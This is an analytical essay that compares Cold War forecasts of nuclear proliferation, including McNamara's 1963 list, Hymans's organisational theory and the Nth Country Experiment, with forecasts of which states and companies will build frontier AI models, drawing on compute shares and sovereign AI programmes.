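Robert McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy of February 1963 allows a rough test of whether judging motives helps, because it named states and also rated how much they wanted the bomb. He wrote that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and that many others could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduced his table of countries. These are the entries for the eight:

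| State | Years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had undeclared weapons by 1970 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
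| Australia | Unclear | Low | Never built one |
| South Africa | No entry | No entry | Built six warheads, later dismantled |

Two of the eight had weapons within the decade, and four got them eventually. Of the three states that McNamara rated moderate or higher, China and Israel built a bomb and West Germany did not. Keeping only those three correctly excludes Sweden, Japan and Australia, but it also excludes India, which had a low rating, and South Africa, which had none, and both later built weapons.

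Brier scores show how much the filter helps. For a plain yes-or-no forecast, the score is just the share of states the forecaster got wrong:

| Forecast | Score at ten years | Score today |
|---|---|---|
| All eight build | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Only China, Israel and West Germany build | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| None builds | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50 per cent for every state | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row is unfair to McNamara, who wrote only that the eight states might get weapons. At ten years the motivation ratings clearly improved the forecast. Over the longer run they did worse than giving every state a 50 per cent chance, because two states that the filter had dropped went on to build weapons. Eight cases can't prove much either way, but the pattern makes sense, because a rating of what a government wants applies to the government of the day and goes out of date.

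McNamara's table partly allowed for this by making the ratings for India and Japan depend on China, which tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. A forecaster who then put both countries back on the list would have been right about India and wrong about Japan, so the number of errors would have stayed the same.

The ratings could also be wrong from the start. Lavoy writes that India had been running a covert bomb programme for more than a decade before 1966, which fits badly with its "low" rating. The Egyptian government was rated as keen as Israel's, but it was more than ten years from a first test and later gave up, so motive alone was no better a guide than means alone.

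The intelligence agencies' next estimate, in January 1966, focused more on states' motives. The analysts thought only India was likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years, and named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the states most likely to want one over the next decade. Three of those four eventually built a bomb, compared with three of the twelve in the top tier of the 1960 capability list. The analysts thought South Africa would need substantial outside help. Lavoy says they read its motives correctly but underestimated its ability to build a bomb on its own.

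Lavoy quotes American analysts who, by 1985, attributed the long run of overestimates to incentives that had "not been as strong as once thought". Most governments that became able to build a bomb had not come to want one.

### Where the chips are

The AI equivalent of a reactor count is a count of computing power. All the counts agree that the United States has the most and that China is second, but they differ a good deal on the size of China's share. The table sets side by side Microsoft's figures for data centres of every kind, as Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* gave them, an estimate of AI compute from the Japanese bank MUFG in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), and a projection from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026):

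| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre capacity (Microsoft) | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Frontier AI compute, 2025–26 (MUFG) | 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI data-centre capacity planned for 2030 (*AI climate trajectories*) | 73% | 5% | 22% |

The first row includes ordinary data centres that store files and run websites, which make China look closer than it is. The last row covers only sites and expansion plans that companies have disclosed, so it probably misses much of what China is building. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 per cent of AI compute today, near MUFG's figure.

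China's homegrown supply is smaller still. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The United States has the most compute and the best models, and China is second in both. Below them, compute no longer matches model rankings. Five of the seven states in Microsoft's late 2025 ranking (South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel) must fall within the last tenth of MUFG's compute total, but so must Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had no model in the top 200.

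Announced projects are a fair equivalent of the 1960 list, since they show who has money, land and power. Europe 2031 names six countries outside the United States, China and Europe with announced sites of a gigawatt or more: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Their plans total almost 24 gigawatts, more than it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Of the six, only South Korea and Canada were on Microsoft's list of builders, which also included Israel, a country not among the six.

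The UAE stands out most. It alone has announced a 5-gigawatt project, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it with the United States as the most attractive place to put a data centre, mainly because companies can get power there quickly. The report estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. But added capacity may not make the UAE better able to train a model, because a foreign company could own the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre and rent them to an American laboratory.

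The same gap between owning chips and building models exists inside the United States. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google and Meta had models among the leaders by mid-2026, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the five. Epoch AI also points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top laboratories. A forecaster ranking American companies in 2022 by the chips they owned would have put Oracle well above Anthropic.

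### What governments are paying for

Governments have noticed that they hold few of the chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, one of the index's compilers, puts the total at 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classes 32 per cent of them, or about 44, as model projects. Some of these only adapt existing models such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

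Most of the rest is infrastructure, and its share is growing. CNAS (2026) found that 80 per cent of the projects from the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres and access to chips, up from 62 per cent in the previous six months. So governments are buying capacity first, which can serve many purposes besides training a model.

India has the most projects, with 11. Its main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees, or $1.14 billion (*Sovereign AI*, 2025), for public computing power and open models in India's many languages. Results include two models from the company Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (*The Institutional Scaling Law*, 2026). The larger has fewer parameters than GPT-3, released in 2020. Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about 27 times as many as Sarvam's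 larger model. Size is a crude measure of capability, though. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matched the much larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a plan by South Korea and Nvidia to install more than 260,000 Nvidia chips in national cloud services. By Stanford HAI's count, the world's stock was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Counting each Korean chip as one H100, which is probably too low for newer chips, the plan comes to about 1.5 per cent of that stock. The model that put South Korea in Microsoft's ranking came from a private company, LG.

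The UAE has produced two families of open models, Falcon and Jais, with Jais built around Arabic. Its most prominent target is for using AI in government, where it wants to work with Microsoft and the Emirati firm Core42 to have the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Saudi Arabia has set up HUMAIN, a company funded by its sovereign wealth fund, to work on everything from data centres to applications.

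The European Union is setting up "AI Factories" around its public supercomputers and supports OpenEuroLLM, a project for 24 languages. Mistral, the only EU developer whose model put its country on Microsoft's list, is a private French firm. Several European governments also have their own projects. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) describes GPT-NL, a model for the Dutch language and culture that the Dutch government began funding in 2023; an open Swiss model from 2025; and a British Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million.

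Japan's position in frontier AI resembles its position on nuclear weapons in 1963. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists computing clusters that SoftBank, Fujitsu, NEC and others run or have announced, and both Japanese and foreign cloud companies operate in the country. Japan has the firms, money and engineers, but in late 2025 it had no model in the top 200.

Few of these programmes aimed at the frontier, so it would be wrong to count them all as failed attempts to reach it. A government can get a good Dutch or Hindi model cheaply. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training a usable national model for Brazil or Mexico would cost $8 million to $14 million with H100 chips, and $19 million to $32 million with older ones. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The budget for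 India's entire mission could pay for dozens of usable models, but it is roughly a thousandth of the close to $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the AI industry now spends each year on data centres and equipment.

Like the 1960 list, the study of Brazil and Mexico shows what the two countries could do but does not forecast that they will do it.

### What it means to want a frontier model

The intent to build a bomb came from a head of government and a few advisers, whereas the intent to build frontier AI usually comes from a company that expects to earn its money back. LG, Mistral and Moonshot are building models for customers, and no government had to order them to. Forecasting whether France will have a frontier model in 2028 therefore depends at least as much on predicting whether investors will keep paying for Mistral's training runs as on predicting what the French president wants.

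Governments have motives of their own, and the main one at present is fear of depending on foreign AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for states to pursue national AI: technological sovereignty, national interest and soft power. Chatham House finds that many middle powers distrust American cloud and AI providers and worry about the legal risks of relying on them. CNAS argued in February 2026 that many countries were hedging in case Washington changed the rules or restricted access.

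In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, even one living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to such models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

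Buying access to another country's model is like relying on an ally's nuclear weapons. A state gets much of what it wants without building its own, but it has to trust the supplier or ally. As long as it does, a capable state has a good reason not to build. Singapore, Norway and Ireland are among the world's heaviest users of AI, and none of them had a frontier-level model in Microsoft's ranking. South Korea has its own developers but has also become one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing markets, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*.

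On this reasoning, the June directive should push more states towards building frontier AI, just as analysts in 1963 expected doubts about America to push West Germany towards building nuclear weapons. It is too early to tell whether it will. The rise in infrastructure projects that CNAS counted runs only to the end of June, so the directive can't have caused much of it.

The comparison is also imperfect because states have one more option with AI. A state that lost faith in its ally's bomb could build its own, find another ally or go without. A state that loses access to American models can also download a Chinese one with open weights, and nobody can switch that copy off. Chinese models are worse, but by less than one might expect. In tests by British and American government institutes in July 2026, one of them, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack,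 against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. A government that can accept the weaker model has less reason to train its own, even if it no longer trusts Washington.

### Does compute bind harder than uranium did?

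Forecasters who count chips can reasonably reply that AI is different. Dozens of states could eventually make a crude bomb, so whether they did depended on whether they wanted one. Very few states can train a frontier model. If lack of compute rules out nearly every state, wishes matter less, and a list of states with the capacity should predict better.

This reply is stronger for AI because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising, whereas Canada kept its ability to build a bomb while declining to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Over three years that comes to between 8 and 43 times, so a state that could just afford a frontier model today and didn't raise its spending would fall far short of the cost of one by 2029. They also write that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing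 power behind frontier AI. Poleg, in *Data Dashboard*, finds from Epoch's database that the same two account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The top of the nuclear lists did not match the actual builders this closely. The 1957 ranking put Canada, which never built a bomb, first and China, which did, near the bottom.

So capacity probably predicts who will lead in AI better than it did for the bomb. It is a poorer guide to how far behind the others will be. By MUFG's figures, China has a fifth of America's compute. If every country's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the world rate Stanford HAI reports, China has about as much compute as America had 16 months ago (ln 5 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.35 years). Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so a forecaster relying on this estimate would have put China more than twice as far behind as it was. The estimate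 is crude, since national totals are a weak guide to the size of any one training run.

Counting chips is also partly circular, because companies buy AI chips after deciding to train or run models. xAI, for example, bought its chips while it was becoming a leading developer. Its compute in 2025 predicts its success in the same sense that a plutonium separation plant would have predicted a bomb, since the decision was made before anyone could count the result. The forecasters of 1960 counted earlier and more general resources, such as industry, scientists and money. The fair AI equivalent is the wealth and talent a country had before anyone there decided to compete, and by that measure Japan and Germany should have been ahead of Israel.

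The purpose of a nuclear plant can be unclear. In 1963, analysts warned that a plutonium programme in its early stages was "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Data centres are more ambiguous, because the chips used to train a model can also run trained models for customers, and a gigawatt site in India or Brazil may only ever be used for that. A forecaster who sees one being built still has to find out who will rent it and whether any tenant plans to train a model from scratch.

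## How much does organisational difficulty hold states and firms back?

A government that has the means to build a nuclear bomb, and decides to, may still fail. Cold War forecasters mostly treated building the bomb as a matter of engineering. They estimated how many years a state's industry would need and assumed that a government willing to pay would have a bomb in about that time. But several governments paid for a decade or more and never got one.

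### Why later bomb projects did worse

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted 17 states that had launched a dedicated effort to build a bomb. All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten begun between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, taking about 17 years on average, and Iran's was still going.

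Most specialists had expected later nuclear weapons programmes to be faster than the first ones. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American weapons programme, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised country with enough money and determination could have a bomb in under three years. The physics was no longer secret, and most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they started. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each finished within six years without that experience.

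The average of 17 years covers a wide range. Hymans's chart gives South Africa 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. The list of projects also depends on judgement. Hymans started from a widely used dataset, added Yugoslavia and removed Argentina, but reversing both changes would still leave three successes in ten projects. Some of the states that did not succeed may have lost interest, which would make them poor evidence of incapacity. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers in McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, suggests that Brazil needed a bomb less as its surroundings became safer.

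Hymans attributes the decline to how leaders treat their scientists. A bomb project needs thousands of people to do tedious, exact work for years, and he argues that they do it well when they control their own work and take professional pride in it. Strong institutions protect scientists from meddling, but where a ruler governs through personal favour, nothing stops him from changing the plan, promoting a relative or threatening the staff. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans accepted that export controls and inspections had had some effect in recent years, but thought the main cause of the slowdown lay inside the states.

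### Iraq and Libya

Iraq is his main example of failure. According to Mark Hibbs's summary of the case in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2013), the Iraqi project was making slow progress until Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein, took it over in May 1987. Kamel abruptly switched from electromagnetic uranium enrichment to gas centrifuges. He bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny, and set deadlines that the scientists could not meet. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he ordered a crash programme. When the war ended in 1991, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars and had accumulated no enriched uranium from the centrifuges.

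Kamel also had no technical training. According to a review of Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics* in The New York Review of Books, the scientists kept him happy with technical reports he couldn't understand. The regime had already arrested and tortured one of the programme's leaders, Hussein Shahristani. When a colleague, Jafar Dhia Jafar, tried to defend Shahristani, the regime put Jafar under house arrest and still expected him to direct parts of the work.

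Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks this evidence is weaker than it looks. Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who insisted on his own variant of the electromagnetic method over a proven one and kept his teams from talking to each other. He also points to Iraq's shortage of technicians and its weak industry. If Saddam's style of rule ruined the bomb project, it is also hard to explain how the same regime built missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Jafar's mistakes were still management failures, but a politician did not cause them.

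Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed many of the people involved, blames the state more than one bad manager. She argues in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that such rulers weaken their own institutions to stay in power. Nobody can then plan or review a complicated project, and the leader can believe it is doing well when nothing works. But she also writes in War on the Rocks that Iraq was close, and would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans's dataset starts the Iraqi project in 1982, so it would have taken about 13 years, compared with nine for China and 18 for Pakistan. If she is right, bad management delayed Iraq by several years, and the war then kept it from getting the bomb.

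Libya failed much more completely. Its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with no results. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, who gave up because nobody came to the lectures. In the late 1990s Muammar Gaddafi turned to A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who sold nuclear technology on the black market, and bought centrifuges and plans for a Chinese weapon. Khan's package was supposed to need little expertise, but the Libyans never got it to work and gave it up in 2003. In CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer sums up the difference by saying that Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's.

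Motive also matters. At a seminar at VCDNP, a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, she argued that neither leader had made the bomb his top priority. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell a failing project from one its government only half wants.

### Could a forecaster have used this?

Forecasters can rate a state's institutions before it starts a project, so Hymans's theory should be useful to them. Fuhrmann's review classes ten of the 17 states as having the personal style of rule that Hymans describes, because they score low on an index of government capacity. Four of the ten got the bomb (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with six of the other seven (all but South Korea). Fuhrmann considers the Soviet Union the same kind of regime, although it is not on his list. Counting it with the ten changes the totals to five of eleven and five of six.

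The start date matters at least as much as institutions, so the evidence supports Hymans less strongly than it seems to. China and India began before 1970, when every project succeeded regardless of its institutions. Of the eight low-scoring states that began later, only Pakistan and North Korea succeeded. The only other later starters were South Africa, which succeeded, and South Korea, which did not. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of weak institutions from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other changes around 1970. A forecaster could still have learned that a late starter with weak institutions had roughly a one-in-four chance of success, whereas the usual assumption was near certainty.

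The Soviet and Chinese successes also show that a harsh ruler can run one project well. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of the Soviet bomb. When Beria complained that some physicists were politically unreliable, Stalin is supposed to have told him to leave them alone because "we can shoot them later". Mao gave the Chinese project to Nie Rongzhen, whom Hymans considers an organisational genius, and let him run it. Hymans's theory fits both cases if it is about how a leader treats the project, but not if it is about the type of regime. Foreign analysts can look up the type of regime, but they usually learn how the leader treated the project only afterwards.

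### What blueprints leave out

Even a well-run project has to learn skills that nobody has written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that such tacit knowledge is crucial to making a bomb. In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they define it as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, so documents can't pass it on. They also argued that if the experienced designers died without training successors, the world would have to reinvent the bomb.

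Their best evidence comes from states that already had plans for a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the design, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and took longer still. In a newspaper article on their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists admit that the Soviet delay was partly due to the effort of producing plutonium in a country ruined by the war.

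*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in a CIA journal, describes a case in which plutonium was not the problem. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion did not even knock down the tower that held the device. The designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar designs and materials, which probably explains some of the failure. Dennis also reports that a good astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a competent weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War.

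Dennis concludes that a lack of skill slows a nuclear programme but doesn't stop it. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and Dennis thinks this hardly sped Pakistan up. But the Soviet Union and Britain lost only a few years by having to learn for themselves, so a lack of tacit knowledge alone can't explain why Libya had nothing after three decades.

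### Three physicists and a library

The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, which the Livermore laboratory ran from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a bomb. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), Livermore hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and gave them access to unclassified publications and the laboratory's computers. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

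They chose a plutonium implosion bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A uranium bomb would have been quicker to design, but they found implosion more interesting and thought it had more potential. They finished the design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A State Department announcement called it "a workable nuclear weapons design", and James Frank, the veteran designer who edited Livermore's report, told them the explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima's.

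Censors removed most of the evidence on whether the bomb designed in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, read what was left of the laboratory's own critique. Its reviewers had run the design through secret computer programs, got results that disagreed with the physicists' figures, and thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch. Livermore never built the device, and its first two real bombs had failed.

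Even if the design was good, it was the cheapest part of a bomb. The report's cost appendix assumed a reactor and processing plants that could make 50 kilograms of plutonium, at a typical price of $60 million. Running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. The physicists also didn't have to shape the explosives, machine the plutonium safely, or deal with politicians changing their plans halfway through. Livermore had picked them carefully. Frank said they ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

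The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that secrecy about design would not keep a determined state from getting the bomb. It can't be used to estimate how many states would succeed, because it tested none of the steps at which Iraq and Libya failed. Published papers on training AI models have a similar limit, since EleutherAI failed to match GPT-3 even with OpenAI's published settings.

### Money and reorganisation

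*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) offers a more general theory of why some states adopt a new weapon and others do not. A state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and it must be able to change how it recruits, trains and operates to make use of it. The more a weapon costs, the fewer states adopt it, and those that cannot afford it look for a substitute such as an alliance. The more reorganisation a weapon requires, the more it favours states whose armed forces can reorganise, even over richer states whose forces can't.

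Hymans uses "organisation" to mean a state's ability to run the project that makes the weapon, while Horowitz uses it to mean the armed forces' ability to absorb the weapon. By Horowitz's measure, the bomb was expensive but required little organisational change, since an air force could deliver it with bombers and crews like those it already had. That would explain why cost and alliances mattered so much, but not why Iraq failed to build a bomb despite having a billion dollars to spend.

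Applied to AI, the theory predicts that few developers will train frontier models, because the cost rises every year, and that others will give up and use someone else's model. A start-up has nothing to reorganise, but a large established company has to take chips away from teams that already make money, commit them to a single training run that may produce disappointing results, and give a small group of specialists the authority to run it. Rich start-ups should therefore do better than their size suggests, and rich established companies should do worse.

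### Developers that fell behind, quit or caught up

These are some of the best-known cases from 2023 onwards:

| Developer | Resources | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Planned to own 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024 | Released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception; back near the top with Muse Spark in the first half of 2026 |
| Inflection | Raised $1.3 billion in June 2023; about 70 staff | Claimed results close to GPT-4 in March 2024; Microsoft hired its head and most of its staff the same month |
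| Aleph Alpha | Announced more than $500 million in November 2023, though much of it was not equity | Turned from competing on large models to helping customers use AI in 2024 |
| 01.AI | Valued at $1 billion within a year of its founding in 2023 | Stopped training very large models by early 2025 |
| xAI | Twelve founders in 2023; raised about $12 billion in 2024 | Had 100,000 chips running in Memphis after 122 days of work; among the leaders by July 2025 |
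| DeepSeek | Money from a Chinese hedge fund; fewer than 200 staff | Trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 chips |
| Xiaomi | Profits from phones and other devices | Went from a 7-billion-parameter model in April 2025 to one of 309 billion that December |

Meta is the clearest case of a developer that had the chips and still fell behind. The stock it planned to have by the end of 2024 was more than three times the size of xAI's first cluster, though Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and place advertisements. xAI still had the better models in 2025. After Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory and offered researchers from rival firms very high salaries. Less than a year later it had a new model, Muse Spark. The reorganisation probably explains much of the recovery,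 but Meta was also buying more chips during that time.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that good organisation can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took 30.8 million chip-hours to train. Five months later, DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on weaker chips to train V3, which did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. The $5.6 million cost it gave covered only the final run, not the research before it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his researchers could use the company's chips without asking for approval, which is close to what Hymans recommends. But he also said that his problem had never been money, but the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

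A forecaster should treat Inflection, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI as firms held back by cost rather than bad management, because none of them clearly failed at the technical work. Inflection said it came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. All three companies had raised enough for one or two models but could not see how to pay for more. Aleph Alpha's founder said in 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business. They all ended up depending on a larger company or on other people's models, much as Horowitz's theory predicts for states that cannot afford a weapon.

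The fast entrants also acquired tacit knowledge by hiring people who had it. xAI's founders came from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, among others, and Xiaomi recruited Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models. In the 1930s, laboratories that had only the published papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not get one to work until they hired a student of its inventor. Bomb designers were much harder to recruit, although Iran found a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. An AI company with enough money can hire experienced staff in months, whereas the Soviet Union had to develop its bomb-making skills over four years, so lack of experience should delay new AI developers less than it delayed new nuclear states.

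These cases don't give a base rate, because they are the famous ones and leave out dozens of firms that stalled quietly. Judging an organisation after seeing its results is also unreliable. If Llama 4 had been excellent, the same commentators might have praised Meta's management. Hymans's assessments have the same problem, since he knew which bomb projects had succeeded before he judged how well their leaders had run them. To use organisation in a forecast, somebody would have to rate developers before their next models come out, then compare the ratings with how the models perform.

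### Will AI agents replace experienced staff?

Skills that are tacit at first can later be automated. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Early on, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision, might similarly automate the engineering behind large models.

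In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) suggest that language models could walk less experienced staff through steps in building a bomb that used to need a specialist. They also cite Alexander Montgomery, who expects the weak institutions that slowed earlier nuclear programmes to have trouble absorbing AI too. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is a general-purpose product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. Neither side has measured the effect. Allison and Herzog's model of the race between hiding a programme and detecting it starts from scores that they themselves assigned.

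Cottier's figures suggest roughly how much agents could save AI developers. In his average project, salaries came to about a sixteenth of the compute cost, so replacing every employee with free agents would cut the combined bill by only about 6 per cent (1 ÷ 17), or by a quarter at the low end of his range. Preventing mistakes could save more. He estimates that about three-quarters of what OpenAI spent on compute for GPT-3 went on experiments and failed attempts. An agent as good as an experienced engineer might avoid some of that spending, which would help inexperienced teams most.

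Agents may help the leading companies more than their rivals, because the leaders can use their best agents before anyone else and have more chips for testing the agents' ideas. Rivals have to either use an open model that is months behind or wait for a public release, which the developer can withdraw, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

The evidence from 2026 does not yet show followers catching up. If agents helped followers more than leaders, the Chinese lag should have shrunk as agents improved. The ten-month lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code is, if anything, evidence of the opposite, though it is only one model, and export controls on chips may be hiding some of the benefit from agents. For now, agents are a good reason to expect more firms to reach any fixed level of capability, but not to forecast a shorter lag behind the best model.

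## Do forecasters over-react to surprises?

Forecasts of nuclear proliferation became gloomier after China's first test in 1964 and again after India's in 1974. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023 and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 have had a similar effect on predictions about AI. A surprise shows that something in the old forecast was wrong, so some revision is right. It is harder to judge how much to revise, and for which countries.

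### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, a CIA report had given mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Steury (2005), found that three years of work had made the forecast worse. The 1946 forecast was a plain range, 1950 to 1953, and each revision put more weight on the end of that range.

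The analysts, many of them nuclear physicists, based their forecast partly on how much uranium the Soviets could get. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ore abroad, and prewar geological surveys showed little ore inside the Soviet Union. The analysts also used the American project to estimate how long a Soviet bomb would take. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet one.

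The analysts had better evidence than their estimate of ore reserves, but they kept to that estimate. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much pure calcium had no use except in making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Espionage explains only part of the error. Burr (2009) credits Soviet spies with saving the Soviet program a year or two, but the forecast was wrong by almost four years.

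The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That is true if one counts from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had called possible, rather than from the date they had called most probable.

At first the analysts corrected too little. On 20 September 1949, after American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test, the CIA's analysts produced another paper that estimated mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Then the estimates went too far the other way. In October, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, predicted as many as 200 Soviet weapons by mid-1954,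 which Yusuf calls a gross overestimate. The test was good evidence that the Soviets could make a bomb, but it gave little information about how many they would have.

### China's test of 1964

American analysts had been expecting a Chinese bomb for years. In 1962 they thought it might be delayed by several years, but a special estimate in July 1963 warned that a test might come within the year. They were surprised that China used highly enriched uranium as the fuel, because the CIA had not expected China to have any before 1966, and probably not until 1968 or 1969.

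China's test alarmed people because China was poor, and the first four nuclear powers had all been industrial countries. In January 1965 President Johnson's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". It thought the test had strengthened a belief that a country needed only modest industrial resources to build a bomb. If India or Japan decided to build one, the committee argued, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and then nobody could expect West Germany to hold back. Unless governments acted, it said, the spread might speed up within "a matter of months".

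China's 1964 nuclear test did not set off a rapid spread of nuclear weapons. India tested ten years later, and Japan, West Germany and Egypt never built a bomb. Israel began to build its arsenal in 1967, but its prime minister had taken the basic decisions in 1962, as Burr (2012) notes, so China's test can't have been the cause.

The intelligence agencies reacted more calmly, and their October 1964 estimate kept their earlier forecast of little proliferation. It lowered the chance of a Swedish bomb to less than even, because Swedish opinion had turned against one. But it gave India a better than even chance of deciding to build weapons within a few years, which was too high. The agencies had expected Israel to try for a bomb in their 1963 forecast, but they now wrongly moved to thinking it had probably not decided. The Wilson Center finds the same two errors in the next estimate, from 1966.

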